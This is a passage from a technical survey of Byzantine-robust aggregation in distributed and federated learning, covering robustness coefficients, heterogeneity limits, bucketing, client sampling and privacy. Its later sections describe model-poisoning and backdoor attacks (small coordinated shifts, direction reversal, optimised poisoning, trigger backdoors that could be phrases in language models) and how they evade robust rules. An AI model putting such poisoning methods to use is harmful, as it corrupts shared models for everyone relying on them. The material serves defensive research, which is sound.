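Coordinate-wise rules also help when faults are scattered. Suppose each of ten machines corrupts a different coordinate of its vector. Every vector contains an error, so Krum has to return a corrupted vector. But each coordinate has only one false value among ten, so its median is safe. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one of its inputs can be resilient in this setting.

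### The robustness coefficients κ and κ*

Krum's theorem depends on how honest estimates are distributed. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces this with a condition on the reports themselves. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where the sum runs over S and x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The condition covers every possible S because the server does not know which n − f participants are honest.

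This coefficient also appears in the bound for training. When honest workers send the full gradients of their own data, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the final squared gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. G² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ.

A rule that satisfies the condition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so a published κ may reflect a loose proof more than a poor rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, from February 2026, defines κ* as the smallest value that works, or equivalently the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all reports and choices of S. Any proven κ is an upper bound on κ*, and the ratio in any example is a lower bound.

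No rule can have κ* below f/(n − 2f). Chen, Zhang and Huang proved a limit for an assumed number of attackers f̂, which reduces to this one when f̂ equals f. The same argument with zeros and ones proves it. With eight zeros, two ones and f = 2, the rule must return 0. If both ones are honest, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the honest values is 0.1875, so the ratio is one third.

### A worst-case proof for MultiKrum

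*Byzantine Machine Learning* gives the first proof that MultiKrum has a finite κ*. The proof has two parts and uses the version of the score that sums the squared distances from each vector to its n − f closest vectors, including itself, and divides by n − f.

An honest vector's score cannot exceed its average squared distance to the honest group, because the score is computed from the vectors closest to it. Across the honest group, these distances average twice the honest variance. MultiKrum selects the vectors with the lowest scores, so their average score is at most twice the honest variance.

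Second, a vector with a low score must be near the honest mean. At least n − 2f of its n − f closest vectors are honest, or six when n = 10 and f = 2. The vector is close to these honest vectors, and they cannot all be far from the honest mean. Together, the two parts limit the error even when some selected vectors are Byzantine.

The resulting upper bound equals Krum's when m is small. If few participants are Byzantine, the bound starts to fall once m passes about 17% of n, and it is lowest at m = n − f. This agrees with the experiments the paper cites, in which MultiKrum was more robust and faster than Krum.

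### The rules compared

This table gives the order of the number of operations per round. For MultiKrum, it lists either the bound for m = n − f or Krum's bound, whichever is smaller.

| Rule | Byzantine participants tolerated | Proven upper bound on κ* | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | none | dn |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 4 · ((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | dn |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | dn log n |
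| Geometric median, to precision ε | f < n/2 | 4 · ((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | dn + d/ε² |
| Krum | f < n/2 (original version: f < (n − 2)/2) | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | dn² |
| MultiKrum | f < n/2 | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | dn² |
| Bulyan | f ≤ (n − 3)/4 | none in these papers | dn² |

All the bounds grow without limit as f approaches n/2. The factor of n² comes from comparing every pair of vectors. With 100 participants there are 4,950 pairs, which a data centre can handle, but a round with 10,000 phones would require comparing about 50 million.

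For ten participants, two of them Byzantine, the universal lower bound is 0.33. The bounds for each rule follow, except for Bulyan, which would need eleven participants.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| MultiKrum, m = 8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 7.8 |

The lower bound for MultiKrum comes from an example in which two participants send −1, six send 0 and two send 0.99. The 0.99s have slightly better scores than the −1s, so MultiKrum averages the 0.99s with the zeros and returns about 0.25. If the participants that sent 0.99 are Byzantine, the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is then 0.25, about 1.3 times the honest variance of 0.1875.

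### What the table supports

The upper bounds rank the trimmed mean first, MultiKrum second and Krum last, but the ranges overlap, so the proofs don't establish that order. *Byzantine Machine Learning* leaves the exact coefficients of the medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem, but in this case a short calculation gives them for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Both rules are furthest from the honest mean when the two false values lie at the same end. The trimmed mean then averages the six honest values nearest that end. The average of six out of eight numbers can differ from the overall mean by at most √(1/3) standard deviations, so κ* is exactly 1/3, the lowest possible. Similar reasoning gives exactly 1 for the median. These values also hold for vectors, because squared errors and variances both add up over coordinates.

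The coordinate-wise median therefore has a better worst case than MultiKrum here, even though its published upper bound is higher. Ranking the two rules by their upper bounds would put them in the wrong order.

Even an exact κ* may not predict which rule trains the better model. *Fixing by Mixing* reports an experiment on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, in which honest workers held very different data. Each rule was tested against five attacks, and the table gives its lowest accuracy across them. Training without attackers reached 98%.

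| Rule | Upper bound on κ* | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 27% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 58% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 19% |
| Krum | 8.4 | 10% |

The geometric median did best in the worst case, though the trimmed mean has the lowest bound. The coordinate-wise median did far worse than the geometric median, even though they have the same bound. Accuracy varied by ten percentage points or more between runs in some of these settings, so small differences mean little. The value κ* describes the worst possible reports in a single round, while a trained model depends on the reports that particular attackers send over many rounds.

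κ* also does not show which coordinates contain the error. In the example with a million coordinates, the squared error of 810,000 is only 0.81 times the honest variance, so even a rule with κ* = 1 could make it. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean satisfy their bounds in each coordinate separately, so they cannot make such a concentrated error in a coordinate where the honest values are close together.

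The trimmed mean is a sensible first candidate if the designer has a cautious upper limit on f, because it has the best possible worst case and needs little computation. The geometric median is also worth trying when participants hold different data. MultiKrum is generally preferable to Krum because it uses more of the honest reports and needs about the same computation. Bulyan is worth considering if fewer than a quarter of the participants could be Byzantine and the designer wants to compare whole vectors without leaving single coordinates open to attack.

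## Why the threshold falls below one half in federated learning

In federated learning, clients hold different data, the server usually receives updates from only a few of them in each round, and privacy measures may prevent it from inspecting individual updates. Each of these can reduce the tolerable fraction of Byzantine clients to well below one half.

### Unusual honest clients

An aggregation rule based only on the clients' reports cannot reliably separate an honest client with unusual data from an attacker. If it ignores every unusual update, it may lose the only information about a rare disease. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this ambiguity causes an unavoidable error. For any training algorithm, there is a set of clients for which the final squared gradient is at least of order αG², where G² measures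 how much the honest gradients differ. Training for longer does not reduce this error.

Robust rules can do harm even when every client is honest. If 11 clients send 1 and 10 send −1, the mean is about 0.05 but the median is 1, so nearly half the clients have no influence on the size of the result. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using 20 honest workers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the data was split unevenly among the workers. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits.

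Attackers can exploit this without sending anything that looks false. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine workers copy the same honest worker, so that worker's data count several times. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original. When five of 25 workers did this, accuracy was 92.7% with the plain average but only 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median.

### Gradient dissimilarity

Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest client i's loss and ḡ the average over the n − f honest clients. Their losses satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every setting of the parameters,

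(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

The variance of the honest gradients is at most a fixed amount, set by G, plus a multiple, set by B, of the squared length of the average gradient ḡ. G covers the disagreement that remains at the best common model, where ḡ is zero, while B accounts for disagreement that grows with ḡ.

Earlier theory mostly used G alone. Allouah and colleagues show that this is too restrictive even for least-squares regression. In their example, one client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The variance of the gradients is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. But the variance equals the square of the average gradient, θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

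B can be large when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case bound of 2(L/μ − 1) on B², where L is an upper limit on how sharply any client's loss curves and μ is the least curvature of the average loss. If L is ten times μ, B² could be as high as 18.

### The limit of 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within ε of the best possible only if

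f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The theorem covers smooth, strongly convex average losses with G above zero. Its proof compares two scenarios that look identical to the server. A simplified version needs nine clients:

- Three have gradient θ, so the best parameter for them is 0.
- Three have gradient θ − z, so the best parameter for them is z.
- Three have gradient 0 everywhere, because θ makes no difference to their loss.

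The best parameter for the honest six is z if the clients that favour 0 are Byzantine, and 0 if the clients that favour z are. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least z/2 in one of them, and z can be arbitrarily large. This happens even though only a third of the clients are Byzantine, because the indifferent clients' gradients don't help the server tell which of the other two groups is honest.

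With n − 2f indifferent clients, the variance of the honest gradients is (n − 2f)/f times the squared length of their average. The condition allows this when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). In the full proof, the indifferent clients' losses have a slight curvature that shrinks as z grows. With no indifferent clients, the argument becomes the one with two equal camps, which gives the limit of one half.

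The next table applies the theorem to 100 clients. The last three columns give the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which multiplies G²/(8μ) in the error bound.

| B | Byzantine fraction must be below | Most Byzantine clients | Factor at f = 10 | Factor at f = 15 | Factor at f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 16 | 0.25 | 1.5 | no guarantee |

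At B = 2, going from 10 to 15 Byzantine clients makes the unavoidable error six times as large.

Robust gradient descent can match these limits. If the server's rule has robustness coefficient κ and κB² is below 1, the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most κG²/(1 − κB²) plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. With the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), this condition on κB² becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with a coefficient that low, but the trimmed mean achieves it, because the earlier calculation for ten participants works for any n and any f below n/2.

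Byzantine clients may also slow training. For strongly convex losses, the proven convergence rate contains the factor 1 − κB². With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and B = 1, this factor is 2/3, so the bound allows for 50% more rounds. No one yet knows whether any method can avoid this slowdown.

### Experiments near the limit

Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding examples of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, all with nearest-neighbour mixing, described below. Every combination failed with four or more Byzantine workers, when they made up more than a quarter of the total. The formula gives a limit of one quarter when B² = 2, but the researchers could only estimate B roughly for this task. The result therefore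 supports a threshold below one half but does not confirm the formula.

In a test on a least-squares problem, where μ and L can be calculated exactly, the measured error and the error bound rose with the Byzantine fraction in much the same way. Above a fraction of one quarter, though, the bound was larger than the untrained model's loss, so it gave no useful information.

### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the inputs to a robust rule more alike before the rule sees them. In each round, the server does the following:

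1. It shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each, with a smaller last bucket if necessary.
3. It averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages.

In the example with 11 clients at 1 and 10 at −1, buckets of two average −1, 0 or 1, and their median is 0 in almost every shuffle. The method resembles Chen, Su and Xu's use of fixed groups, but reshuffling stops the same clients from losing out every time.

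Bucketing, which averages updates in groups of s before aggregation, divides the variance between honest inputs by s. But it can also multiply the Byzantine fraction by s, since one bad update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. As Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, s = 2 can reduce a breakdown point of one half to one quarter.

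Karimireddy and colleagues measured its effect with s = 2 in the two digit experiments described above. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

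Bucketing helped every robust rule, but none outperformed the plain average. Averaging would fail completely against an attacker that sent huge vectors. The method also has workers send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, which reduces the noise within each worker but not the differences between workers.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random buckets with a fixed procedure:

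1. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n averages.

With the same 21 clients and f set to 4, each value of 1 becomes the average of eleven 1s and six −1s, or 0.29, and each value of −1 becomes −0.18. The median falls from 1 to 0.29, closer to the true mean of 0.05.

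If a rule has coefficient κ, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

(8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

For the coordinate-wise median with five Byzantine clients in 100, this lowers the proven bound from 4.5 to 2.3. Wang and colleagues note that mixing improves on κ only when the Byzantine fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. That condition comes from the proven bound, but in practice mixing helped at much higher fractions. The next table extends the earlier experiment with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine (24%), and gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks, in percent.

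| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse here. With s = 2, the 17 updates form nine buckets, and four attackers can corrupt four of them, or 44%. All the figures are the highest accuracy reached during training. This overstates how well every method would perform in practice, because a server without trusted test data could not tell when to stop. Mixing also requires an assumed value of f and, like Krum, a comparison of every pair of updates.

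### What these remedies cannot remove

No preprocessing step can bring κ below f/(n − 2f) or raise the limit of 1/(2 + B²), because both bounds apply to anything the server does with the reports. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) illustrates the remaining error with a case built around two honest workers, in which robust aggregation amounts to ordinary gradient descent on the wrong function. Training then converges smoothly to the wrong point, with or without momentum.

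If one model can fit every honest client's data, all honest gradients are zero at that model, so G is 0 and the error from it disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that such a fit is common in deep learning, where models have more parameters than they need. The honest gradients also become more alike as training proceeds, which makes attackers easier to spot. But their convergence theorem requires B² to be below a constant divided by α, so a larger model does not remove the threshold.

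Giving clients more data may also raise the threshold. For linear regression, *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) separates the differences between honest gradients into three parts: differences in the clients' true parameters, noise in the labels, and chance variation in which examples each client draws. Only the chance variation grows with the distance from the solution, so it plays the role of B². It shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so larger samples should move the threshold back towards one half in that setting.

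Wang and colleagues show that centred clipping, another robust rule, is equivalent to the Huber-loss rule described earlier. In both, a distant false report still exerts a fixed pull, however far away it is. Their own rule gives no weight to reports beyond a cut-off distance, and it outperformed competing rules in most of their image-recognition tests. They report a breakdown point of one half, but assume a fixed bound on honest differences, which corresponds to B = 0. The cut-off can also exclude honest clients. When 45% of clients are Byzantine, their formula sets the cut-off at about 1.1 times honest clients' typical distance from the mean, even if the current guess is exactly right.

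In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have clients share only a representation, the part of the model that turns raw inputs into useful features. Each client keeps its own final layer, or head. In each round, a client fits its head to its own data, then sends the server a gradient for the representation only. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule.

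Their error bound has no permanent term for differences between clients' models, and the remaining error shrinks with more rounds or more data per client. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to a single model shared by all clients. The proof assumes that one representation suits all honest clients, that each client fits its head exactly, and that κ is small enough. If some honest clients need different features, the original problem returns.

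### Sampling clients

A server with thousands of clients usually picks a few at random for each round, and a sample can contain a larger Byzantine share than the population. Suppose 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients per round. At least five of the ten are Byzantine in about 3.3% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round is just over 50% within 21 rounds and 96% within 100. Larger samples reduce the risk quickly.

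| Clients per round | Chance per round that at least half are Byzantine | Chance of this within 100 rounds | Chance of this within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 23% | 73% |
| 30 | 0.023% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Heterogeneity makes small samples even riskier. When B = 1, the limit is one third, so a sample of ten clients exceeds it if four or more are Byzantine, which happens in 12% of rounds.

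Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients the server should draw. For T rounds and a desired probability p that no round has a Byzantine majority, a sufficient number is

ln(4T/(1 − p))/D + 2, where D = −½ · ln(4α(1 − α)),

with the first term rounded up. For 500 rounds and p = 0.99, this gives 26 clients when 10% of the population is Byzantine, 57 at 20%, 143 at 30% and 601 at 40%. The formula is cautious. At 20%, the exact probabilities allow a sample of about 40. But no sample much smaller than the formula's, by more than a constant factor, can be safe.

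In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, a network for recognising handwritten characters failed to train when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round.

Byzantine clients must stay below half of each round's sample, and the aggregation rule must also be set to tolerate as many of them as the worst round contains. With 15 Byzantine clients among 150, the researchers drew 26 clients per round and set the rule to tolerate 11 Byzantine clients, or 42% of the sample, although only 10% of all clients were Byzantine. The lowest possible κ is 0.125 for the whole population and 2.75 for that sample. Drawing more clients per round narrows this gap, but when 20% of clients are Byzantine, the order of the error in theory stops improving beyond about 190 clients per round.

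The same paper examines clients that take K local steps before reporting. The error caused by attackers is then of order κ(σ²/K + G²), where σ² is the noise in a single gradient estimate and G² measures the differences between clients. More local steps average out the noise if each step is small enough, but they do not reduce G².

### The conflict with privacy

An attacker may be able to use a client's updates to work out whether a particular record was used in training, or even to reconstruct it. Secure aggregation protects clients by having them add random masks that cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. The server can compute the average from that total, but a single malicious client can control the average. The server can't use a median or a distance-based rule instead, because those need the individual updates that the masks hide.

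Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one person's or one client's data, usually by adding random noise. If clients add the noise themselves, a standard deviation of s in each of d coordinates adds d·s² to the variance of the honest updates. With a million parameters and s = 0.01, the added variance is 100. This noise makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones and increases the error they can cause, since a robust rule's squared error can be κ times the honest variance. Adding noise after aggregation avoids this, but someone must first combine the updates without revealing them.

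Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, do this without a server by turning the median into a series of secret counts. For each coordinate, the protocol works as follows:

1. It takes the midpoint p of the range of possible values.
2. Each participant secretly submits 1 if its value is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
3. Small committees of participants add up these answers in encrypted form, include random noise, and reveal only the noisy total.
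4. If the total is more than half of n, the median is probably at or below p, so the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the upper half.

Finding a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 counts. A Byzantine participant can change each count by only one, because the committees replace any answer other than 0 or 1 with 0. The noise matters less in large groups. If the privacy budget for one coordinate is ρ = 0.01 (a smaller ρ means stronger privacy), the noise has a standard deviation of about 23 votes, which is negligible among a million participants but more than half the size of a group of 40.

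Touat and colleagues tested their protocol with up to a million participants and reduced the heaviest communication load on any one participant nearly a thousandfold compared with the closest competitor. The protocol works only if fewer than a quarter of participants are Byzantine, because of its committees and its method of multiplying hidden numbers. Heterogeneity, measured by B, can lower this limit further. At B = 2, no method can tolerate more than one sixth.

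Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, keep the server and have each client add noise before reporting. The server can then apply any rule with a finite κ to the noisy updates. Clients also clip their updates, which limits the noise needed, and average them over time, which smooths out some of it. The proof does not assume that gradients stay below a fixed size, an assumption that earlier proofs for such combinations often made and that is false even for a simple quadratic loss. Its error bound still has a privacy term that grows with both the number of parameters and the Byzantine fraction. The experiments used only small networks and handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

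## Testing a rule against attacks inside its threshold

A robust rule can still produce a poor model when the number of Byzantine participants is below its limit. The rule then keeps each round's error within some multiple of the honest reports' spread, but attackers can push in the same direction every round. In the earlier example with normally distributed reports, a 10% Byzantine share could shift the median by 0.14 honest standard deviations. With 100 honest reports, the median's random error is about 0.125 standard deviations, so the attack is hard to detect in a single round. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 14 standard deviations, while the random errors mostly cancel and total only about 1.25.

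### Small shifts in every coordinate

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack built on this idea. The colluders estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest reports in each coordinate, using only the data on the machines they control. They all send the same vector, which differs from the mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation in every coordinate.

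The multiple of the standard deviation depends on how many honest workers lie further out than the colluders. If 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, two such honest workers are enough for the colluders to control the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that a shift of 1.75 standard deviations would achieve this, but their calculation counts all 50 workers. Counting only the 26 honest ones gives about 1.4.

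The same vector can also defeat Krum. Suppose 12 of 51 workers are corrupt, and honest vectors have d independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest vectors are then a squared distance of about 2d apart. A false vector shifted by 1 from the honest mean in every coordinate is also about 2d from each honest vector, but the colluders all send the same vector, so the distance between their vectors is zero. Krum scores each vector by adding up its 37 smallest squared distances to other vectors. The total is about 74d for an honest vector and 52d for a false one, so Krum returns a false one. This attack spreads the change over the whole vector instead of concentrating it in one coordinate, as the hidden-coordinate attack described earlier does.

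Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A fifth of the 51 workers were corrupt and shifted their reports by one standard deviation. The accuracy drops in the table come from the paper and must be relative, because the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The last column is calculated from these drops.

| Rule | Drop in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
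|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The number of corrupt workers was within every rule's stated limit, yet Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were corrupt. The plain mean did best because averaging reduced the attackers' shift to 0.2 standard deviations. It is still unsafe, because the attackers could have one worker send a huge vector while the others run the subtler attack.

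The damage also depends on the task. When the researchers shifted every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation and used no defence, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. A rule that passes a test on handwritten digits may therefore do much worse on a harder problem.

### Reversing the direction of a step

A combined gradient can be close to the true one and still point the wrong way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that training needs a guarantee that the inner product of the true gradient and the combined one is not negative. When it is negative, a small step increases the loss. As training nears a solution, the true gradient shrinks, so even a modest error can reverse the direction.

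In one example, three honest workers send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

For the coordinate-wise median, Xie and colleagues prove that attackers one short of a majority can reverse the expected direction if the gradient in every coordinate is smaller than

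σ/√(n − f − 1),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the honest noise in any coordinate. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, this is 0.29σ. The proof covers any noise distribution with that spread. If the noise is normal, attackers can reverse gradients of up to about 1.67σ.

Against Krum, the attackers instead send identical copies of a short vector that points against the gradient. The theorem covers a false vector a tenth as long as the honest mean only if there are more than 884 honest workers. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, however, the attack broke Krum with 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, and the median failed with 12. These fractions, 44% and 48%, are at the limit of what each rule allows, so the results are weaker evidence about small groups of attackers than those from Baruch and colleagues.

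*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as ḡ + ζa, where ḡ is an estimate of the honest gradient, a is a direction and ζ is a size. In the first attack, a is the negative of the vector of the honest gradients' standard deviations. In the second, a is −ḡ, so an attacker who sets ζ to 1.1 sends −0.1ḡ.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

An attacker who knows the rule can search for the most harmful report that the rule will accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats this as an optimisation problem and reports substantially higher error rates for four robust methods on four datasets. Two defences adapted from work on poisoned data helped in some cases but not others.

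*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) makes the search more effective. The attacker starts from an estimate of the honest average, fixes a harmful direction and looks for the largest step in that direction that gets past the rule. If the rule is unknown, the attacker keeps the false report within a small distance of the honest ones, since most robust rules accept reports that close.

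In tests on CIFAR-10 where attackers could not see the honest updates, the earlier optimised attack reduced accuracy by 11.8% and the attack from Baruch and colleagues reduced it by 30.0%. The new attacks reduced it by 45.6% when the attacker knew the aggregation rule and by 44.5% otherwise, so keeping the rule secret gave almost no protection. Studies of such attacks typically assume that up to a quarter of the clients are malicious.

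Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also propose a defence that resembles the filtering method described earlier, but it first reduces the number of coordinates so that the server can handle large models. On CIFAR-10, it cut the largest accuracy loss from 36.8% to 6.1%. The attack they designed for this defence did the most damage to it, so a test without that attack would have made the defence look better than it was.

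### Why rules without memory fail

Attackers who coordinate over many rounds can exploit rules that treat every round as new. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove a limit for any training method whose result stays the same when each round's reports are shuffled among the workers. This includes methods that use the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum or Bulyan. For each such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

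ασ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient estimate and μ is the curvature of the loss.

A simplified example shows why memory matters. Suppose 100 workers estimate a gradient that is a single number. In the first case, all workers are honest, and each has a 5% chance of drawing a rare example and sending 19; otherwise it sends −1. The true gradient is 0, so training should stop. In the second case, honest workers always send −1, so the true gradient is −1 and training should continue. But ten Byzantine workers together send as many 19s as chance would have produced in the first case, and otherwise send −1. In both cases the server receives about five 19s and 95 −1s per round, so a rule that ignores who sent each value must be wrong in one of them.

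A server that tracks the senders can tell the two cases apart, because the 19s come from all 100 workers over time in the first case and always from the same ten in the second. If different workers could be Byzantine in each round, the server would lose this evidence, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the limit would then apply to every method. They suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot keep returning under new names.

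A quadratic example explains the form of the limit. Attackers who imitate rare honest gradients can shift the average by about √α · σ. If the loss is μx²/2, training stops where the gradient, μx, equals this shift, which leaves a loss of about ασ²/(2μ).

The theorem applies only when there are at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so a rule may still succeed against a handful of attackers. Such attackers can still do harm over time. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, observe that earlier attacks coordinated the malicious clients within each round but not across rounds, so their effects partly cancelled. Their attack keeps the same direction throughout training. Tests that use only the older attacks may therefore underestimate the damage.

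### How momentum exposes a steady push

Momentum, the running average of gradients that workers also send with bucketing, gives the training method a memory. In each round t, honest worker i combines its new gradient g with its previous average:

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ + β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance eventually falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 19, and its standard deviation by 4.4. A constant shift does not average out, so a false report that was one honest standard deviation from the mean is now 4.4 honest standard deviations away, where a robust rule can limit its effect more easily. With β = 0.99, the distance is about 14. Attackers can shrink the shift to stay hidden, but this also reduces the harm they do.

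The workers have to do this averaging themselves. If the server only averages its own combined results over time, shuffling the reports still doesn't change the outcome, so the theorem still applies.

When honest workers draw from the same distribution, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that worker momentum with a suitable rule brings the average squared gradient down to the order of

√(σ²/T · (1/n + α))

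after T rounds. The error now tends to zero, but attackers slow training down. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the term in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many rounds.

They use centred clipping, which takes each report's difference from the previous round's result, shortens it to length τ if it is longer, and adds the average of these differences to that result. Their proof covers only Byzantine fractions up to 10%, although they expect that a better analysis could raise this limit.

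They also tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 in the test of the direction-reversing attack. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Each experiment ran at least twice, too few times to settle small differences. Momentum is harder to use with phones that take part only occasionally, because their stored gradients come from a much older model.

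### Backdoors need a separate test

The attacks described so far reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on these inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, as *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) explains. The trigger could be a pattern of pixels or, in a language model, a phrase.

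Baruch and colleagues added a bright square to the corner of some images and trained the corrupt workers' models to label those images as class 0, while keeping the parameters close to the honest ones. Twelve of the 51 workers were corrupt. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary images and the percentage of images with the square that were labeled class 0.

| Rule | Digits, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ordinary | Digits, triggered | CIFAR-10, triggered |
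|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Mean | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

On the digits, the robust rules lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, while the backdoor worked almost every time. An operator who checked only average accuracy would probably not notice the attack. The mean resisted this version better, but it failed on every triggered digit when the attackers used a larger shift and put more weight on the backdoor.

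A low robustness coefficient κ does not rule out a backdoor, because κ only limits how far the combined report can be from the honest average, and a small change in the right direction may be enough to plant one. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem from the attacks on training that their theorems cover.

Some published success rates may be too high. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, found that popular attacks and defences did worse under common conditions than their papers had claimed. It also found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their results. Many attacks needed so much extra training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline.

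### How many attackers are realistic?

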